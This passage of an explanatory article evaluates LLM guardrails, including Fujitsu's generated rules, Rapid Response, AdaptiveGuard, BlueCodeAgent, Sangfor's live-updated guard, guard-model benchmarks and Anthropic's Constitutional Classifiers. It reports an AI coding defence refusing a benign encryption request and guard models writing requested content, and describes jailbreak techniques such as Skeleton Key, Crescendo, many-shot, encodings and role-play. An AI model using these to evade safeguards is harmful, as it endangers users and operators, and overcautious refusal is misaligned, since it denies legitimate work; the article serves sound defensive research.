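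The test used GPT-4o, a Mistral model and a version of DeepSeek's R1 with about seven billion parameters. Kojima reports that the defence helped the DeepSeek model most. That version is far smaller than the full R1, so the result may not apply to the full model.

The result also doesn't show that the defence recognised attacks better when protecting DeepSeek, because a more vulnerable model can benefit more from the same defence. If the defence reads only the prompt, it should block the same prompts whichever model it protects. Suppose that, without the defence, 60 of 100 attacks would succeed against DeepSeek and 10 against GPT-4o. If the defence blocks 80% of those successful attacks in each case, it prevents 48 on DeepSeek and 8 on GPT-4o.

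In the same series of tests, Fujitsu tampered with a knowledge graph, a structured collection of facts that a model consults before answering. Inserting or deleting facts reduced DeepSeek's accuracy more than the other models'. As with indirect prompt injection, a filter on the user's message can't prevent this. Kojima presents other tools against similar attacks on documents. One detects web pages stuffed with keywords to raise their search ranking and masks the keywords. Another looks for phishing addresses.

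Kojima presents the hypergraph defence separately from the generated guard rules and doesn't say whether the guardrail product uses it. The hypergraph defence's results are therefore not evidence that the generated rules work.

### "Optimal" rules and new attacks

Fujitsu's product page and Kojima both call the defences the system applies "optimal". A defence can only be optimal for a stated goal and among stated alternatives, and Fujitsu states neither. The garden shop's configuration C, by contrast, was the best of five under explicit limits on false blocks, delay and cost.

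The software may simply find a rule suited to each weakness. It is unclear whether the defence agent chooses among prepared defences or writes each rule from scratch, because Kojima's slide mentions both applying the best defensive technique and generating the best rules.

Fujitsu also claims on its product page that the scanner assesses how well a target could resist new attacks, because it tests complex attacks as well as simple ones. But a complex attack isn't necessarily new. For example, a ten-turn conversation designed to extract the shop's code name is complex, but Fujitsu already knows about it if it is in the scanner's collection. A target that resists it might also resist unfamiliar attacks, but to find out, Fujitsu would have to test the target on attack types that were not in the scan.

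Fujitsu researcher Ofir Manor says in the company's interview that traditional security relies on predefined rules and therefore struggles with unknown attacks that fall outside them. He is explaining why Fujitsu uses AI agents to protect computer networks, but the same problem affects guard rules written from known attacks. An agent may write a rule faster than a person could, but the rule will stop unfamiliar attacks only if it covers more than the examples it was written from.

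Repeating the original scan can't reveal how much a rule covers. Suppose the scan found 40 successful role-play attacks on the shop's assistant. The narrow rule is a list of phrases copied from those attacks. The broad rule is a written policy against attempts to change the assistant's identity, which a second language model applies. These are invented results:

| Messages tested | Blocked by the narrow rule | Blocked by the broad rule |
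|---|---|---|
| The 40 attacks from the scan | 100% | 100% |
| New role-play attacks | 15% | 85% |
| Encoded attacks, a type missing from the scan | 0% | 5% |
| Ordinary customer questions | 0% | 6% |

In a second scan with the same prompts, the two rules would look equally good. The broad rule is much better at stopping variants, but at 5,000 questions a day it would turn away 300 genuine customers. Neither rule stops many encoded attacks. The developer needs all four measurements to choose between the rules, and the second scan provides only the first.

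### What Fujitsu has not disclosed

Fujitsu's announcements, product page, slides and interview contain no such evaluation of the generated rules. They also don't specify the format of the rules or the criterion for choosing them.

The format of the generated rules determines how easily the developer can inspect and correct them. Vainshtein, who leads Fujitsu's generative AI trust research, lists input and output filtering, policy enforcement and real-time anomaly detection as types of guardrail. The generated rules could be any of these.

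Fujitsu says that the rules reject malicious prompts "deemed to require action", but doesn't explain whether software or a person decides which findings lead to a rule, or how severe a finding must be. For example, one company might want a rule against the grandmother prompt, while another might prefer to allow the role-play.

The lack of a false block rate is more serious. Hofman's example of a successful block is a user who claims to be doing research and asks for the main components of the explosive TNT. An encyclopaedia would contain that information. A garden shop loses nothing if its assistant refuses to give it, but a chemistry tutor that refused would be failing a student. A single false block rate from Fujitsu wouldn't be enough to judge the guardrails for both applications, but it would give buyers a starting point.

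Testing the rules on held-out attacks would show whether they stop anything beyond the prompts they were generated from. With 25 attack types, Fujitsu could generate rules from the findings on 20 and test them on the other five, then repeat this with different types left out so that the result didn't depend on a single split. Researchers have run similar experiments on other defences built from observed attacks.

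Fujitsu says its wider security technology can deploy countermeasures within hours of a threat's discovery and cut the cost of on-site security work by a third. The page gives no method or data for either claim.

The OECD's *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails* lists the product in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry isn't independent evidence either, because it repeats Fujitsu's claims and includes no use cases. The OECD states that neither it nor its member countries vet or endorse the tools in the catalogue.

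Customers may be able to learn more than the public. Fujitsu says in its Hiroshima Process report that during contract negotiations it gives customers information about its AI systems, such as precision, recall and an evaluation of the model's vulnerabilities, at the level of detail they require. A prospective buyer could ask for the guardrail's false block rate and its results on attack types that the defence agent had not seen.

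### Promptfoo's adaptive guardrails

Like Fujitsu, Promptfoo sells guardrails based on scan findings. Promptfoo makes a tool for testing LLM applications and calls its product adaptive guardrails. TechRepublic's claim that other vendors' technologies only help with detection is therefore wrong, at least now.

Promptfoo's *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* shows the kind of findings that such a system could use. Promptfoo divides more than 1,600 prompts into 39 tests and rates the severity of three as critical, five as high, 15 as medium and 16 as low. The report counts prompts and tests separately, whereas Fujitsu's advertised total mixes up prompts and vulnerabilities.

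R1 passed 75% of the prompts on security and access control, with 36 failures, and 48% of those on legal compliance, with 373 failures. Software that wrote rules first for the category with the most failures would start with compliance. But these figures imply that Promptfoo sent about 717 compliance prompts and only 144 security prompts, so much of the difference in failures comes from how many prompts the scan sent in each category. A developer whose assistant can open customers' records might reasonably want the 36 security failures fixed first.

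## Rapid response: defences built from a few observed attacks

Fujitsu has published no test of whether its generated rules stop attacks that were not in the scan. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), some of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran such a test on five other defences. They noted that attackers had broken many new defences within hours of release, so they studied how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few of them succeed.

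### From one attack to a thousand examples

The experiment simulated these steps:

1. The developer observes a few successful attacks of each kind, or even just one.
2. A language model writes many similar attacks, which the researchers call proliferation.
3. Software updates the defence using the observed attacks, the generated ones and ordinary harmless requests.
4. The researchers test the updated defence on further attacks of the same kinds and on altered versions of them.

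In the second step, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B received one successful attack and a different harmful goal. It summarised the attack's strategy, then wrote a new attack that applied the strategy to the new goal. For example, if a role-play had revealed the garden shop's code name, the model might write role-plays to extract customers' addresses or staff salaries. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. Proliferation stays close to a known attack, unlike automated red teaming, which usually looks for unfamiliar ones.

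Some of the generated attacks did not ask for anything harmful. In one case, the model had to adapt a jailbreak to a request for bomb-making instructions, but it wrote a request for a community warning device made from household items. A filter trained on this example learns to block a harmless request.

### Five ways to use the examples

All five defences act on the user's message before the target answers, so they don't hold up the answer while it is being written.

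| Defence | What the software does with the examples | What happens to a new message |
|---|---|---|
| Generated patterns | A language model writes a text pattern for each example | The filter blocks the message if any pattern matches |
| Similarity classifier | An embedding model turns each example into numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple classifier trains on them | The classifier blocks the message if its numbers resemble those of attacks |
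| Prompted guard | The software stores the examples | A guard model sees the five most similar examples, then gives a verdict |
| Defence prompt | A language model writes a short reminder that neutralises each example | The software adds a reminder written for a similar attack |
| Fine-tuned guard | A guard model trains on the examples and an equal number of harmless requests | The retrained guard gives a verdict |

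The guard model was Llama Guard 2, a ready-made classifier from Meta. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

### Why a pattern misses a rewording

A text pattern describes a sequence of characters, often with gaps. A pattern that matches "pretend" followed by "pirate" catches many versions of the pirate role-play, but misses a request to talk like a buccaneer.

In the experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five attempts to write each pattern. The software accepted a pattern if it matched the attack and matched none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. Claude was also told to write patterns that would catch similar jailbreaks, but neither check tested for this. A pattern that copied one odd phrase from the attack could pass both. The second check even favours narrow patterns, because general ones are more likely to match a harmless prompt.

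Writing thousands of patterns covers more wordings, but each pattern also blocks some legitimate questions. Suppose the shop has 5,000 patterns, and each one wrongly matches one legitimate question in 100,000. If these errors are independent, the shop wrongly blocks 1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of legitimate questions.

Fine-tuning fits a single model to all the attacks and harmless requests, so the model can learn what the attacks have in common. Wang and colleagues expect trained classifiers to cope better with new jailbreaks than fixed rules do. The results only partly support this, because the similarity classifier also did much worse on altered attacks. This may be because its embedding model stayed fixed, so the classifier could use only the distinctions that model already made.

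### Attack success and refusals

With one observed example of each kind of attack, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on further attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions. These are relative reductions, averaged over the target models. If 40% of attacks had succeeded before the update, about 0.2% and 2.6% would succeed afterwards.

The generated patterns also cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than fifteenfold after one example. However, they lost much more of their protection when the attacks changed. The prompted guard kept more of its protection, and the defence prompt sometimes worked better on the altered attacks than on the originals.

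Without generated examples, 12% of all test attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 attempts at proliferation. The researchers repeated the observed attacks when they had no generated ones, so both training sets were the same size and the gain came from more varied examples. Proliferation roughly halved the attack success rate against the patterns and the similarity classifier but barely improved the defence prompt. With no generated examples, the defence prompt was better than both the patterns and the fine-tuned guard. Using a more capable model to write the examples helped the fine-tuned guard, though not consistently.

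All five defences increased refusals of ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard caused only a very small increase, but the researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because the harmless requests in its training also came from WildChat. They also set its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. Moderation software had already screened WildChat for inappropriate content, so the test probably included few harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a gardener's question about killing slugs.

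The target models are now several generations old, so the success rates are best read as history.

### What "out-of-distribution" meant

Peng and colleagues called the altered attacks "out-of-distribution", a term for data that differs from the training data. All six were variants of techniques already observed when the defence was built.

| Attack | Observed version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
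| PAIR | An attacker model repeatedly refines a prompt | Also misspells and translates words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in code or a table to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the target to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Shows the target many examples of harmful answers | Shows it more examples |
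| Crescendo | Leads the conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in one of two ways | Uses Morse code |

Some versions differ more than others. Adding more examples to a many-shot attack changes little, while Morse code may be quite unlike the encodings a filter was trained on. Some changes had already appeared elsewhere in the training data. The observed version of ReNeLLM could also misspell and translate words, and the altered Crescendo combined gradual persuasion with encoding, which had each appeared separately in the training data.

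The defence sees examples of every kind of attack in the benchmark, so the 93.6% reduction is evidence only about attackers who modify a known technique, which is what the researchers set out to simulate. Even those attackers might do better in practice, because the benchmark's altered attacks weren't changed in response to the updated defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system adapts may be able to design attacks that exploit it.

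### Noticing the first successful attack

The researchers assumed that the developer can identify harmful answers after the target has sent them. They used a classifier based on Llama 3 70B to determine which attacks had succeeded and treated its verdicts as correct, but a developer with a live application cannot be certain which attacks have succeeded.

If a monitor catches a share *r* of successful attacks, and its misses are independent, the average number of successes it misses before the first catch is:

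(1 − r) ÷ r

The judges that Gao compared caught between 6% and 97% of harmful answers. A monitor that caught 97% would rarely miss the first successful attack, but one that caught 6% would miss about 16 on average before catching one. That average assumes misses are independent, but real misses aren't. A monitor that can't recognise harmful answers in a particular code or language may miss every attack that uses it.

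False alarms also do more damage here than in an ordinary scan. If the monitor wrongly flags the slug question as an attack, proliferation could generate hundreds of similar questions, and the updated guard would learn to refuse them all. A person should therefore confirm each attack before the software generates variants of it.

Even quick detection may come too late. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers to cause damage. The garden shop could tolerate an assistant that swears for an afternoon, but it can't take back a leaked code name. The researchers suggest paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, which could give developers earlier warning if well-meaning testers find the same techniques as criminals. Developers would also get some warning if attackers tried a jailbreak on a mild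 request first.

### AdaptiveGuard: treating unusual messages as attacks

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to detect new attacks automatically. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that uses a language model to answer customers' questions.

AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier, based on GPT-2, that labels each message safe or unsafe. It also measures how far the message is from the typical safe and unsafe messages in its training data:

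d(x, c) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the classifier uses to represent message x, μ_c is the average of these lists for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how the training messages vary around these averages. The formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences that are rare in the training data. If a message is far from both classes, AdaptiveGuard treats it as a new kind of attack and updates itself.

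In a test on ten types of jailbreak, this method flagged 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of the messages it flagged were attacks. But attacks made up more than half of the test messages. The figures imply that the method flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary messages. If the garden shop received 5,000 genuine questions and 50 attacks a day, the same rates would produce about 174 false alarms and 48 correct flags, so only about one in five flagged messages would be an attack.

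A harmless but unusual message, such as a customer's question in Zulu about roses, might trigger an update, while an attack in plain English might not. The test may also have been easier than detecting a truly new technique, because the detector had trained on 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection.

The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 attacks of each type for testing and used the rest for updates, one message at a time. AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best performance after two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. When AdaptiveGuard learned the ten types one after another, it blocked all the held-out attacks of each type. This result is weak evidence about new techniques, because the held-out attacks were of the same types as the updates and the researchers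 used only attacks that the detector had already flagged.

It is less clear whether AdaptiveGuard keeps its earlier protection. The paper says AdaptiveGuard retains what it learned about earlier attacks, but describes testing each attack type only after the updates for that type. A test of forgetting would retest the first type after the updates for the tenth.

Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on 314 safe and 640 unsafe messages in ordinary language. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stayed at about 85%. That score is consistent with AdaptiveGuard wrongly blocking anywhere from none to about 72% of the safe messages. If precision and recall were both 85%, it would wrongly block 96 of the 314, or 31%.

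Full retraining, which changes all the model's weights, produced a guard that blocked every held-out attack and had an F1 score of 80.0–80.1% on the ordinary messages. A filter that blocked everything would score 80.3%, assuming that F1 measures how well the filter finds unsafe messages. Full retraining may therefore have taught the guard to refuse almost everything. This is plausible because the updates contained only attacks, whereas Peng and colleagues balanced theirs with harmless requests.

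### BlueCodeAgent: written rules from attack examples

*BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for coding assistants that uses its own red-teaming tools to produce examples of biased requests, malware requests, prompt injections and insecure code, rather than waiting for outside attacks. When a new request or piece of code arrives, software finds the three most similar examples, and GPT-4o summarises them as rules. A language model then uses the rules to judge the request or code.

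This design involves no retraining, so an update can't overwrite what the model already knows. But the software retrieves only three examples, so new ones could weaken protection against an old attack by displacing more useful ones. BlueCodeAgent also doesn't alert its operator to new techniques, so the operator has to run the red-teaming tools again or add examples from elsewhere.

It was tested on "unseen" risks, meaning categories of harm missing from the examples. An example might show bias against one group, and the test might use bias against another. The table gives the average gain in F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) over the same models without the rules.

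| Task | Examples from the same categories | Examples from other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Biased requests | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Malware requests, first set | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Malware requests, second set | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Prompt injection | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Insecure code | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Much of the gain carried over to other categories, except for insecure code. The categories may not have been completely separated, because the paper appears to list viruses in both the examples and the test for the first malware set.

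A new category of harm doesn't necessarily involve a new attack technique. The prompt injection test comes closest to testing a new technique. The examples used instructions to ignore earlier instructions, while the test attacks used false statements that the model had already finished its task. BlueCodeAgent scored 0.99 on this test, but on an independent set of 100 injections and 100 harmless coding tasks it scored 0.40, barely above the 0.37 achieved with a simple safety reminder. A score of 0.40 means it caught between 25 and 50 of the injections, depending on how many harmless tasks it wrongly blocked.

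Guo and colleagues also tested how much the attack examples contribute by replacing them with a general collection of cybersecurity questions and answers. The scores for biased requests and malware remained at 0.95 or higher, so those gains don't depend on having observed attacks. For prompt injection, the score fell to 0.80, below the 0.84 that GPT-4o achieved with no rules, so irrelevant examples can evidently make results worse.

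The rules can also make a model flag too much safe code. On its own, GPT-4o found 121 real flaws and wrongly flagged 116 of 140 safe pieces of code. With the rules, it found 129 real flaws but wrongly flagged 120 safe pieces. BlueCodeAgent therefore runs suspicious code in an isolated environment to check whether the flaw is real, which reduced the false positives to 109. The paper's headline 19.3% reduction in false positives matches the results for running the code without the rules. The same calculation for the full system gives about 7%.

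The generated rules can be too broad. In one of the paper's examples, they treat a request to combine file encoding with a password screen as malicious, partly because the user gives no reason for it. BlueCodeAgent refuses the request, although someone protecting their own tax records might ask for the same program. BlueCodeAgent's full check on a piece of code also takes nearly 29 seconds, which may be acceptable in a code review but not in a customer chat.

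### Updating a guardrail in live use

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor updates while customers are using it. They criticise AdaptiveGuard's trigger because a harmful request that looks like ordinary traffic may never set it off. They also consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so Sangfor's staff collect techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, and supply at least 30 examples of each. Software also looks for groups of at least 30 messages on unfamiliar topics, but a person decides whether they are harmful.

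A language model works out how examples of a new jailbreak technique disguise a request, then applies the same disguise to stored requests. One such technique rewrites requests in classical Chinese. The system disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so the guard can learn that classical Chinese alone isn't a reason to block a message. Each update starts with about 4,000 generated samples, half of them harmless. The system then adjusts the mix to focus on the kinds of mistakes the current guard makes.

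Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours to adapt to a new threat and needs about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. The system has been Sangfor's main way of updating the guardrail since April 2026, and it handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without engineers taking over. Ming and colleagues report that the guardrail kept its general ability to screen messages.

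On six of the new threats, the updated guard outperformed fixed guards up to five times its size. But it had trained on examples of those threats, so the result shows an advantage against variants of known threats, not against techniques the guard had never seen. Most of the evidence comes from a company testing its own product, although the team has published its test sets.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates the collection of attacks instead. At regular intervals, perhaps weekly, it searches for published jailbreak datasets and research papers and adds what it finds to its stores of examples. The developer doesn't need to catch an attack in live traffic, but the search can't find techniques that attackers keep to themselves. Published datasets may also take time to enter the system, because *GuardrailAgent* uses popularity as a sign of quality.

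## Guardrail models tested on unseen attacks

A guardrail can score well on published jailbreaks, as with garak's public library, by recognising prompts from its training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten ready-made guard models on published prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones.

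### From text to a decision

Many guard classifiers are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text is acceptable. Software places the user's message in a template that describes the task, and the guard returns a label, such as "unsafe", or a score between 0 and 1. The software blocks messages that score above a threshold. Suppose the garden shop's guard gives 0.62 to a question about killing slugs and 0.85 to an attempt to extract the code name. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, 0.7 blocks only the attack, and 0.9 blocks neither.

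*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this trade-off with a classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Raising the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false block rate from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also cut the share of indirect prompt injections caught from 67% to 53%.

Accuracy also depends on the template. When Young tried seven templates on the same prompts, the accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B, a small guardrail model from Google, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

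If a guard replies in text, the software also has to extract the verdict from it. Two of the ten guards Young tested sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of replies and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. One of them was given a request for a fake news article to classify and wrote the article instead. An application needs a rule for such replies, and the safer one is to block the message and never show the guard's text to the user.

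### How overlap inflates a score

Benchmark contamination means a model's training data included the test prompts or close copies. Suppose a benchmark has 100 attacks, and 70 were in a guard's training data. If the guard blocks all 70 but only 12 of the other 30, it scores 82%, although it blocks only 40% of the unseen attacks.

A score can be inflated even without copied prompts. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. Many contained only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. It might learn, for example, that anything resembling an email from the energy company Enron is harmless. A separate classifier using the same activations as the first identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time.

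To remove this advantage, Fomin trained the classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. AUC fell from 0.996 with a conventional random split to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. It fell by between 8 and 16.5 points for classifiers built on three other language models.

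The classifier also wrongly flagged more harmless text when the source was unfamiliar. It flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test when its training data included Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources failed to close the gap.

A guard that fails on new data may have memorised the old data, or it may have been built for a different kind of input. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on one public test and zero on JailbreakBench's requests, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But JailbreakBench's harmful requests mostly state their purpose openly, and the detector was built to find prompt injections. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI's detector likewise caught none of the plainly harmful requests. It may not have been suited to them, though it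 also caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are closer to its purpose.

Fomin found that Meta's guards specialise similarly. LlamaGuard caught 97% of harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of harmful requests and 49% of jailbreaks. Which guard scores better therefore depends on the mix of prompts in the test.

The choice of threshold can also inflate a guard's score. *GuardNet* ranks guards using the threshold that gives each one its best score on the test prompts, but a developer can't know that threshold before going live. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a stricter evaluation that removes duplicates across datasets, fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate, and tests on datasets left out of training.

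### Young's ten guards

Young tested guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, along with a community version of LlamaGuard. The 1,445 prompts fell into 21 categories. According to the study's totals, 1,300 came from published datasets: 800 that a guard should block and 500 harmless ones. The harmful prompts included JailbreakBench's requests and jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023.

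Young wrote the other 145 prompts and labelled 135 of them as prompts to block. In 47, the request is presented as research, and in 28 as corporate work such as security testing. The rest include emotional appeals, fictional scenarios and direct instructions to ignore the rules. Many of the techniques in these new prompts had been used before. One of the examples is a DAN role-play, which garak's library already covered.

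The table shows accuracy on both sets. The last column is the share of all harmless prompts that the guard failed to allow, including those where its reply had no readable verdict. The study's comparison omits the community version of LlamaGuard.

| Guard | Published prompts | Unseen prompts | Fall in points | Harmless prompts not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 8.8% |
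| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 12.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 10.2% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 35.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 4.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 34.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 2.7% |

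Two of the study's diagrams show an even larger gap, from 91% to 24%, but they appear to compare Qwen3Guard's score on published prompts with Nemotron's score on unseen ones.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B had the smallest falls in accuracy, and Young suggests that they may be better choices where new attacks are likely. That recommendation is weak because both models were right on about half of the unseen prompts, as a coin toss would be, and a coin toss would show no fall at all. Both also failed to allow more than a third of harmless prompts. Other figures in the study imply that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B gave no readable verdict on nearly 38% of the harmful prompts, so its accuracy depends heavily on how an application treats those replies.

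### Contamination, harder prompts or disputed labels

Part of the fall comes from the mix of prompts. Harmful prompts make up 62% of the published set and 93% of the unseen set, so a guard that allows almost everything will score worse on the unseen set even if it detects attacks equally well in both. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked 22% of harmful prompts overall and allowed 97% of harmless ones. Applying those rates to both sets gives scores of 51% on the published set and 27% on the unseen set, a difference that accounts for nearly all of its fall.

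The same calculation accounts for only three points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop. Its results imply that it blocked about 90% of the harmful published prompts but only 29–36% of the harmful unseen ones.

The new prompts were also harder. The ten guards' average error rates ranged from 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's direct requests, depending on the category, but reached 97% on the new prompts presented as corporate work. Young acknowledges choosing styles that seemed likely to succeed, so the set doesn't represent what an ordinary attacker would send.

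Some of the labels are debatable. The category counts imply that a guard was supposed to block all ten "boundary cases", one of which asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. Another prompt comes from a customer who missed a shop's return deadline because her grandmother had died. A guard trained to detect violence, crime and hate has little reason to block either message, and the garden shop would probably want its assistant to answer both. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards' developers may not have had that standard in mind.

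Ming and colleagues examined six threats that got past Sangfor's live guardrail between April and June 2026. Three used new jailbreak techniques, and the other three were kinds of harm that the guardrail hadn't been trained to block, such as helping people gamble. More training examples of disguised requests might help the guardrail catch new techniques, but someone has to decide that help with gambling is forbidden before the guardrail can be trained to block it.

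Contamination is possible, since the online jailbreaks had been public for at least a year before the study, but Young accepts that the results can't prove it. Harder prompts and disputed labels could also explain much of the fall. A better test would use new requests as blunt as JailbreakBench's. If Qwen3Guard blocked those as reliably as the published ones, memorisation would be unlikely to explain the fall.

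### What happens when software chooses by public score

Suppose a program rejects any of the guards Young tested that allows fewer than 85% of harmless prompts, then picks the one with the highest accuracy on published prompts. It would choose Qwen3Guard-8B. But among the guards that meet the 85% requirement, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did best on the unseen prompts, getting 68 of 145 correct compared with Qwen3Guard's 49. The top three guards on published prompts finished in the opposite order on unseen ones.

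Lowering the limit to 10% would exclude Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. The program would still choose Qwen3Guard over WildGuard, which got about 60 unseen prompts right and blocked slightly fewer harmless prompts. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. The harmless prompts also came almost entirely from the published set, so the study can't show which guard would wrongly block more researchers or security staff.

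Qwen3Guard was better on the published prompts, and a larger sample of them would have confirmed the same choice, so chance in the selection doesn't explain this reversal.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found a similar reversal in a much larger comparison, though not a replication of Young's test. They assembled 32,460 conversations from nine datasets. Three language models agreed on the labels for about 20,000, and people labelled the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned several guards on part of the data from seven datasets and kept the other two for testing. The table shows F1 scores for detecting unsafe conversations.

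| Fine-tuned guard | Same sources as training | Sources left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3% | 36.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9% | 65.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 90.5% | 66.1% |

The four guards scored within one point of each other on familiar sources but spanned 29 points on unfamiliar ones, where the guard that had ranked last came first. A different mix of safe and unsafe conversations may explain part of the fall in scores, because overall accuracy dropped much less, from 89.0% to 81.5% for Qwen3Guard-8B. The mix can't explain the new ranking, since all four guards were tested on the same conversations.

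These guards were retrained, so the scores don't describe the versions a developer would download. The two excluded datasets also consist of chatbot messages and content-moderation examples from other sources, and weren't chosen to represent new attack techniques. Mo and colleagues' own system, which sends each conversation to one or more specialised guards, scored 66.3% on them. It was not meaningfully better than LlamaGuard at separating safe from unsafe content, but it was better at identifying the type of harm.

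### Constitutional Classifiers: training examples from a written policy

Instead of collecting attacks and hoping that they cover the next one, a developer can write down what is forbidden and generate examples from that. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. The developers write a policy, which they call a constitution, listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and obtaining restricted chemicals is forbidden.
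2. A language model writes requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates and paraphrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model also invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. The developers train an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the software stops the answer. The software can't take back what the user has already read, so the classifier has to detect harm early.

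The team looked for the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false blocks. The garden shop's developer chose configuration C the same way.

The automated test compared attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers for chemical weapons. The 5,681 held-out attacks were built from techniques and text changes that the team hadn't used to vary the training examples, and some were entirely new jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This is better evidence about new techniques than Peng and colleagues' test of altered attacks. The result may still overstate how well the classifiers work, because the team appears to have set the thresholds using the same collection of jailbreaks.

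The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The average for all of Claude's users could therefore understate the increase for a garden shop, whose customers ask about pesticides and fertiliser.

### What human attackers found

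Anthropic also had people try to jailbreak an earlier prototype. It offered them up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total on the task, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

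Simon Willison, a software developer who reviewed the test on his blog, was disappointed that it focused on universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Participants did find such jailbreaks. Nine of their 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had earned points with long, general replies.

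In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included encodings, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

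The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in live use it could have responded to the attacks. Still, the system had stopped over 95% of a fixed set of attacks, and people who could learn from their failures got past it in less than a week.

### The 2026 successor

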